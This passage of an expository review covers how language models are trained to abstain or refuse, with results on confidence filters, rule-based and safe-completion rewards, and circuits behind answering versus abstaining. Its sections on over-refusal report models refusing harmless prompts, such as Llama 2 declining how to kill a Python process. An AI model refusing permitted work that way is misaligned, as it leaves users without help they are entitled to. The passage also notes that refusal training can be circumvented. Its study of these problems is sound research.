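| Best reinforcement learning variant | 0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True) filter | 2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

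On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector's risk was 16.2% against the filter's 23.0%. At 85%, the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 21% with a risk of 11.3%. The selector's advantage held for all three seeds. Readjusting the P(True) scores with the same 8,000 labels gave no improvement, so the selector must have learned something that those scores lacked.

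The reinforcement learning results varied too much between seeds to establish which variant was best. For the variant in the table, raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% cut coverage by only 2 percentage points. One reason is that when all the sampled replies to a question are answers, changing the threshold adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group average removes it, so the threshold affects training only when some replies abstain.

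The comparison is uneven because each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000. Automatic grading also required an exact match with a reference answer. One of the researchers reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 marked wrong were right, but correcting them left the selector's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

### Moving a threshold to new questions

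All the methods in the last table scored below zero on Natural Questions, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The filters had learned their confidence values on TriviaQA. At the 65% threshold, the selector should have released answers that were at least 65% likely to be right, but only 54% of the answers it released were right. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA.

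Moon found the same weakness in a P(True) filter. With its values adjusted on TriviaQA and a threshold of 75%, the filter scored worse on PopQA than a prompt that offered "I abstain" as a possible reply. *HalluPrism* (2026) proves more generally that a threshold chosen on one set of questions carries no guarantee for arbitrary new ones. An operator therefore needs some labelled questions of the kind that users will ask.

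Testing a probe on different questions can also show what it has learned. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), using the hidden state improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over using features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did. A probe that mostly recognises difficult kinds of question is still useful, but it may fail on kinds it hasn't seen.

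Filters also have trouble catching confident mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which Mistral 7B gave an average probability of at least 95%. About 75% of them were right, and withholding the least confident fifth raised accuracy only to 78%.

Training a model to abstain doesn't remove these problems. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow thresholds stated in the prompt, but the model did not follow new thresholds consistently, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining.

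### The case for training abstention in

A filter can withhold an answer, but it can't explain what is wrong with the question. If a user asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$, the filter can at best replace the draft with a stock message, whereas the model that Liang and colleagues trained can output a request for the value of $y$. A developer could have another model write the explanation, but that would add a step.

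Filters can also be slow and inconvenient. A filter that scores finished answers prevents the user from reading the reply as the model writes it, and semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers per question. A probe needs much less computation, but everyone who runs the model still has to install it. Li and Gu similarly argue against relying on an instruction to abstain, because it takes up space in every prompt and has no effect once removed.

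Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi used a filter's score to create training data for a model that abstains in a single pass. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), they ranked questions by answer probability and trained each model to say "I'm not sure" on the lowest-ranked ones and to repeat its own answer on the rest. The method needs no reference answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, training reduced the share of answers that were wrong from 44.5% to 16.4%, with the trained model answering 38% of questions. Training on correctness labels instead gave 14.9% at similar coverage, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not test whether the trained model beats the same score used as an external filter. Changing the model's coverage also requires retraining it.

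Training may also work better than a confidence filter when errors are heavily penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models, each for a single penalty, and Moon notes that these did better than an external threshold at high penalties.

A compromise, proposed by Che and colleagues, is to train the model to report its confidence and apply the abstention threshold outside the model. They show why such training has to reward correct answers as well as accurate confidence. With their confidence reward alone, a model that has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and reports 30%, scores 0.79 on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0%, it scores 1. Adding 2 points for a correct answer, as they did, raises the first score to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge their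 own solutions in a similar way, using only answerable maths problems. The models still wrote confident solutions to unanswerable questions, but afterwards gave those solutions low confidence, even outside maths.

The two main comparisons used only questions with known answers, so it is unclear whether an ordinary filter would do as well as learned abstention on unanswerable questions. *TIAR* (2026) tested abstention training on several kinds of unanswerable question and found large differences between them. After R-Tuning, Llama 3.1 8B declined 96% of questions whose answers nobody knows, but only 46% of those with false premises. The main comparisons also used models with at most 14 billion parameters and asked for short factual answers without documents to consult. A longer reply may contain a few wrong claims among many correct ones, and a filter with one score for the whole reply would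 have to release or withhold them all together.

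## Training chat models to refuse harmful requests

Whether a chat model should refuse a request depends on a human-written policy, not on how confident the model is in its answer. Developers have to train the model to follow that policy. OpenAI has described several generations of such training, which differ mainly in how they convey the policy to the model.

### Example refusals and human ratings

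Early chat models learned to refuse in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers trained the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. In the second, people rated several replies to the same prompt, and developers trained a *reward model* to predict the ratings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model towards replies that the reward model scored highly.

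*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at OpenAI to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. For each safety-related prompt, annotators collected four replies and rated them from 1 to 7. If the prompt called for a refusal, they gave a 7 to a short apology with a statement that the model couldn't help, a lower rating to a long-winded refusal, and a 1 to a reply with forbidden content.

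The first model trained on these ratings produced no forbidden content, but it also refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. The data had too few low-rated refusals, so the reward model hadn't learned to penalize mistaken ones. Contrast examples solve the same problem in training with refusal tokens.

Ratings also reflect the habits of the raters. For requests about self-harm, some annotators preferred replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting this kind of error, or changing the policy, often means paying for new ratings. Mu and colleagues trained a model with outdated safety data, and it refused too many harmless requests.

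### Rewards from written rules

Mu and colleagues replaced most of the ratings with *rule-based rewards*. They broke the policy into simple statements about a reply, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "criticises the user's request". A second language model, the grader, reads each reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. If $\phi_i$ is that probability for proposition $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the total reward is

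$$R = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The table shows three replies to a harmful request, with invented numbers. The weights are +2 for refusing, −1.5 for criticising the user and −3 for complying.

| Reply | Helpfulness reward | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 1.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 |
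| Refusal that scolds the user | 1.2 | +0.5 | 1.7 |
| Full answer | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

Without the rules, the full answer would win. To find suitable weights, the researchers generated four replies of known quality to each prompt and minimised

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

over pairs of replies. This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point, as it does for every pair in the table. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in minutes. The method needed human labels for only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

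The next table compares three models. The first column of results comes from human evaluators, and the second from an automated check on prompts flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts that drew forbidden content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 4.0% |

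Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model because it scores best on a measure that weighs safety and helpfulness equally. Different weights could favor the model trained on human ratings. Per 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, the rule-based model wrongly refused about 123 fewer harmless requests than that model but produced forbidden content about 38 more times. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, the rule-based model would be better only if a harmful reply did less than about three times as much damage as a needless refusal. If harmless prompts were ten times as common, the limit would be about 32 times as much damage.

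The grader's quality also affects how often models refuse. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 44%.

### Reasoning from the text of the policy

A model trained on ratings or rule-based rewards never reads the policy and has to infer it from the scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a method that teaches the policy's text to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

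1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related requests together with the relevant part of the policy, and record its reasoning and replies. A grader with access to the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the same grader.

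Like Li and Gu's training on the payphone problem, the third step teaches a model to act as if it could still see an instruction. No one has to write or label any replies.

In one example, a user asks the model o1 how to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't trace them. The model reasons that running such a site may be legal, but that hiding from the police suggests wrongdoing. It then recalls the rule against helping people break the law and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones.

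### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. That choice is hard for *dual-use* requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example involving o3, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment. A user asked for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The material is common in fireworks, and the question read like an engineering exercise. o3 answered in full, with calculations and a list of components. When the researchers asked for the same information in more suspicious wording, it replied only that it couldn't help.

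For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the reward to depend on what the reply contains. One reward model gives the reply a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it follows the policy fully and 0 means a serious violation. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. The table applies both schemes to the pyrotechnics question, using invented scores. For refusal training, it simplifies the reward to one point when the reply matches the label, which is either "comply" or "refuse".

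| Reply | Refusal training, labelled benign | Refusal training, labelled malicious | h | s | Safe-completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with some risky detail | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Under refusal training, the best reply depends entirely on whether the request is labeled harmful, and a bare refusal earns the same reward as one that offers alternatives. A refusal with alternatives is best under the new reward, whatever the user's purpose. GPT-5 gave such a reply, declining to provide specifications or calculations and saying they could enable harm. It then pointed the user to fire safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheets and certified firing systems, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

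Multiplying the scores stops a model from making up for a serious violation by being very helpful. If the reward were $h + s$, the full specifications would score 1.0, almost as much as the 1.1 for a bare refusal. But the product can still favor minor violations. In the table, the overview with risky detail gets four times the reward of the bare refusal. Extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises $h$ by a larger factor than it lowers $s$.

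The fine-tuning stage follows deliberative alignment, except that the model learns three kinds of reply instead of two: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which had required the model to refuse any request for advice or instructions. The new test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a practical guide. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even to give information that the policy otherwise allows.

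### How safe completions compare with refusals

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differs from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The remaining helpfulness comparisons in the table were ties.

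| Comparison | Replies rated safe: refusal training | Replies rated safe: safe completions | Refusal training more helpful | Safe completions more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence. It suggests that the new training made replies considerably more helpful at no cost to safety.

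An automated evaluation on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts gave similar results. In the matched pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, though it fell slightly on illicit malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale of 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so much of the gain may come from adding that information to refusals. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small.

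Yuan and colleagues also graded the potential harm of each unsafe reply to 620 prompts related to dangerous biology. The potential harm was moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the matched pair, the model trained with safe completions was as safe as the other on these prompts and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which researchers train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of just refusing.

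### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is easy to miss in a safety test, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe questions made by slightly changing the safe ones, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. A model has to do well on both sets to show that it can tell safe questions from unsafe ones.

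The next table gives results for three models from 2023. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
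| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that models react to particular words more than to the question's meaning. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions in which the context made a violent word safe. In one case it refused despite recognizing the context, replying that it couldn't explain how to kill someone "whether in a video game or in real life". Mistral 7B rarely refused safe questions, but without a safety prompt it also complied with some of the most dangerous unsafe questions. GPT-4 did best overall, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions. Most of its mistakes involved private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

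XSTest is much easier for newer models. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate 16,000 harder prompts in 44 categories. One model writes a prompt meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, and another judges whether it is dangerous. Several more models then respond to it. The prompt is kept only if at least one of them refuses and a final check confirms that it is harmless. Human annotators selected about 1,100 prompts for the test set.

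In tests of 29 models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Larger models didn't consistently comply more often. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters complied with 78%, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion complied with 56%. OpenAI had praised o1 for its results on XSTest, but here it complied less often than the average model without reasoning training. Deliberative alignment therefore didn't solve over-refusal, at least on prompts this difficult. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had refused.

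Zhang and colleagues also created training data in which each reply distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of a prompt, answers the safe one and warns about the other. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 general examples, then repeated the training with 1,300 of these replies added. Sorry-Bench contains harmful prompts, and OR-Bench is another set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

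| Training data | Sorry-Bench: safe replies | OR-Bench: useful replies | FalseReject: useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 94.7% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| General chat and FalseReject | 95.6% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| General reasoning | 32.9% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| General reasoning and FalseReject | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

The added training data reduced over-refusal in the chat model and made the reasoning model much safer, so reducing over-refusal doesn't always conflict with improving safety. But the scoring makes the result look better than it is, because a partial answer that avoids harmful content counts as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave every prompt such an answer would score 100% without being able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the added data teaches this style of reply. The chat model's 20-point improvement on OR-Bench is probably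 a better guide to how it would handle new prompts than its 41-point improvement on FalseReject.

### What developers now ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow instructions except in specific categories "that require refusal or safe completion". A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026),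 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's aims for its model Claude, Anthropic says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. Anthropic lists faults that Claude should avoid, such as citing unlikely harms, assuming bad intent, lecturing the user, adding needless warnings and judging a request harmful from superficial features. XSTest tests for the last of these.

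A model should refuse some requests even when the user probably means well. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to withhold serious help with biological or chemical weapons even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping an attacker is too high. The threshold rule for abstention also covers this case if $p$ is the probability that the user is legitimate instead of the probability that the answer is correct. If helping a legitimate user earns 1 point and helping an attacker loses 10,000, the model should refuse when more than about one in 10,000 people who send the request are attackers.

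Claude may also help with only part of a task. Anthropic wants it either to do its best or to make clear where it is falling short, and never to pass off a deliberately weak answer as its best effort. Claude may keep its reasons private but must be open about not helping, which Anthropic calls acting as a "transparent conscientious objector". OpenAI goes slightly further in its safe-completion training by rewarding the model for explaining its reasons.

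Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how well 16 models from six developers followed published guidelines. With each company's own model as the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's guidelines, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% against OpenAI's. OpenAI's models were better at avoiding judgmental refusals, but GPT-4.1 was weaker on some other rules, such as those on regulated advice. Both models and both sets of guidelines predate the 2026 documents.

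### Refusal and inability

A refusing model often says "I can't help with that", although it may be able to. Training encourages this wording. In Mu and colleagues' policy, the ideal refusal contains an apology and a "statement of inability to comply". Users can't tell from this whether the model lacks the knowledge or is following a rule. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that the two cases look different inside the model.

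Refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place, which matters for safety because people can sometimes circumvent the training. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, since developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from acquiring the ability.

The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, while trying to preserve general programming skills, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws:

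| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with no material removed | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Removing the material raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor. One likely reason is that finding and exploiting flaws draws on the general programming skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

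Removing an ability by removing training material also has drawbacks that training a model to refuse doesn't. The model can't use the missing knowledge even for permitted purposes, such as helping a company test its own software. It also doesn't learn to decline. If asked for help with an attack, it may try and fail unless its developer also trains it to refuse or to admit that it doesn't know how.

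## Why models answer when they should abstain

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question often invents one, even after its developers have trained it to abstain. Li and Gu found with the payphone problem that this can happen even when the model's hidden states contain a warning. Several groups have looked inside models to find out how they choose between answering and abstaining, and where that process goes wrong.

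### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of familiarity in Google's Gemma 2. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognise.

They first sorted basketball players, films, songs and cities by what the model knew about them. They gave it openings such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and checked how it continued. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each direction's score was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse. For example, a direction active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75.

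The best directions came from the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding a multiple of one direction to the model's hidden state, a technique called *steering*. On questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of the two-billion-parameter Gemma abstain almost every time. It also made the model abstain when asked where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction reduced abstention slightly. In one example, it led the model to give a birth date for a basketball player who doesn't exist.

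The added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden state, so these results may not show what the directions do at normal strength. A better test altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-name direction, and this change also greatly reduced abstention. Steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, and the same directions affected abstention in the chat version. Training a model to say "I don't know" may therefore connect those words to a familiarity signal that the model already has.

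Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it. In another small Gemma chat model, one direction helped predict whether an answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

### Abstaining by default

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about familiar and unfamiliar people. It used a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues that replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. Researchers can then map which internal features raise or lower the probability of an output token. Like a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a feature tends to be active for a recognisable kind of content.

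When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of him, but when it continued plain text outside the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". The tracing suggests that the chat model abstains by default. Features that are active in any conversation with a user feed into the features that lead to "I can't answer", and unfamiliar names strengthen these "can't answer" features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

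Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-name features in the question about Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". But the account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be strong and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku abstain on the question about Jordan.

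The default can fail when a name is only partly familiar. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it couldn't name one. Karpathy's name activated some of the known-name features, though more weakly than Jordan's. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

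| Name | Default push to abstain | Removed by familiarity | Remaining push to abstain | Push to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Batson | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Abstains |
| Andrej Karpathy | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Invents an answer |
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Answers correctly |

When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, Haiku abstained on the Karpathy question too. The explanation fits these examples well, but the researchers traced only a handful of prompts, too few to tell how many invented answers arise this way.

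### Measuring the lean towards an answer

Familiarity can't explain every invented answer, because some questions about well-known subjects have no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied such questions in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: KUQ, whose unanswerable questions have no known answer; SQuAD 2.0; and MuSiQue, whose questions require information from several documents, one of which is sometimes missing.

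They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. From replies to other questions, they compiled a list $\mathcal{A}$ of 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). If $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, the *commit-abstain margin* is

$$\Delta = \max_{t \notin \mathcal{A}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For example, if "Yes" scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 11, the margin is 3 and "Yes" is about 20 times as likely.

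The sign of the margin, though based on a single token, matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then withdrew it. The measure would probably work less well for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable ones. The table shows five of the ten models.

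| Model | Unanswerable, leans towards answering | Answerable, leans towards abstaining | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 45% | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 16% | 0.88 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 9% | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 25% | 0.75 |

Qwen 3.5 9B gave the fewest unsupported answers of the ten models, but largely because it abstained more readily in general. Ministral was better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, yet it answered three times as many unanswerable ones as Qwen did.

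### Finding the components that matter

A model builds its final hidden state as a running total. In each layer, several attention heads, which move information between positions, add vectors to the total. So does a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. With a standard approximation, the margin splits into one contribution from each of these components:

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

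Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ covers the few remaining terms. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked an open research question: whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The feed-forward sublayer in layer 19 added 8.3 to the margin, while the one in layer 27 subtracted 2.7. The total margin was 7.9, and the model answered "Yes".

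Such a breakdown doesn't show what would happen if a component changed, because later components respond to earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by *gating*:

1. They picked 72 to 87 promising components in each model and gave each a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The model's own weights stayed fixed.
2. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
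3. Starting from the result, they repeated the adjustment twice, once with a pressure that pushed every gate open and once with a pressure that pushed every gate shut.
4. If a gate stayed open despite the pressure to shut, they labelled the component *commitment-promoting*. If it stayed shut despite the pressure to open, they labelled it *abstention-promoting*. Gates that simply followed the pressure belonged to components that made little difference.
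5. They ran the procedure from ten random starting points and kept components that had the same role in at least eight.

The remaining components, called the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The initial selection limited how large the circuit could be, but testing four times as many candidates in three models added at most two components of each type.

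### Early commitment and late correction

When the contributions are added up layer by layer, the total moves towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstains. When the model correctly abstains, the later layers pull the total sharply back towards abstaining. When it wrongly answers, the total keeps moving towards answering until about 90% of the way through, and the correction that follows is too small to make the model abstain.

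The positions of the components fit this pattern, though only weakly in some models. In the first 80% of layers, components that promote commitment outnumbered those that promote abstention in all ten models, by ratios from 1.1 to 3.4.

Making the correction stronger does not solve the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues tripled the output of the abstention-promoting components, the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they leaned towards abstaining rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. The total number of errors barely changed, much as if the researchers had only moved the threshold for abstaining.

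Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the outputs by up to 1,000. Amplifying commitment-promoting components almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying abstention-promoting ones did not eliminate unsupported answers. They conclude that the abstention signals are intrinsically weaker. However, the test is biased towards answering, because every token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer. A model with badly distorted hidden states would probably produce a token outside the list, whichever components caused the distortion.

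The labels can also be misleading, because the gates depend on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, regardless of which way it pushes. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it always pushes towards answering. By the same rule, a component that subtracts 2 on unanswerable questions and does nothing on answerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although this is the kind of signal that should make a model abstain.

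This may help explain why the models, oddly, answered more often after the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components. The models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of the test questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. The layer-by-layer totals are better evidence for late correction because they don't depend on the labels.

The circuit also accounts for only part of the decision. Ministral 3B wrongly answered a question about a Scottish election even though the circuit's contributions added up to −5.2, which strongly favoured abstaining. Contributions from outside the circuit raised the margin to +1.4.

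### A policy that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question is answerable. It made the right decision on 81.4% of test questions, compared with 69.2% when the sign of the margin was used to decide. It also reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. A network that read the same number of components from outside the circuit was right 69.4% of the time, so the choice of components mattered.

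The policy did less to prevent unsupported answers. The figures for each benchmark work out to:

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered: margin | Policy | Answerable questions declined: margin | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |

On average, the policy only lowered the share of unanswerable questions that received an answer from 30% to 24%, and on MuSiQue it more than doubled that share. The large improvement on KUQ may partly reflect the style of its questions, since open research questions often look different from ordinary factual ones. The unanswerable questions in the other two benchmarks look more like the answerable ones.

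Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from a better threshold, because the researchers tuned the policy's threshold on separate questions but left the margin's threshold at zero. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so the policy also ranked questions better.

The policy also worked on two new sets of questions without retraining. Average accuracy rose from 87% to 92% on HotpotQA, which replaces supporting passages with misleading ones, and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions have no definite answer. These averages include Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, for which the researchers located the circuit and trained the policy again. Even these two models are small compared with leading chat models. The experiments also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, such as Haiku's mistake about Karpathy.

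### Whether confidence causes abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's confidence determines when it abstains, using questions that all had answers. In the first of four phases, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions without being able to abstain, and the researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer, adjusted to match actual accuracy. They added an option to abstain in the second phase, steered the hidden states of one model in the third, and told the models what confidence threshold to use in the fourth.

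GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second phase. Its confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of 77%, it abstained about half the time.

However, GPT-4o's abstentions were poorly chosen. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it answered when it could abstain. Per 1,000 questions, abstaining removed 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones. Abstaining on the same number at random would have removed about 205 wrong answers and 361 right ones. GPT-4o's confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, could have supported much better choices. The instructions may have contributed to the problem, because they included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

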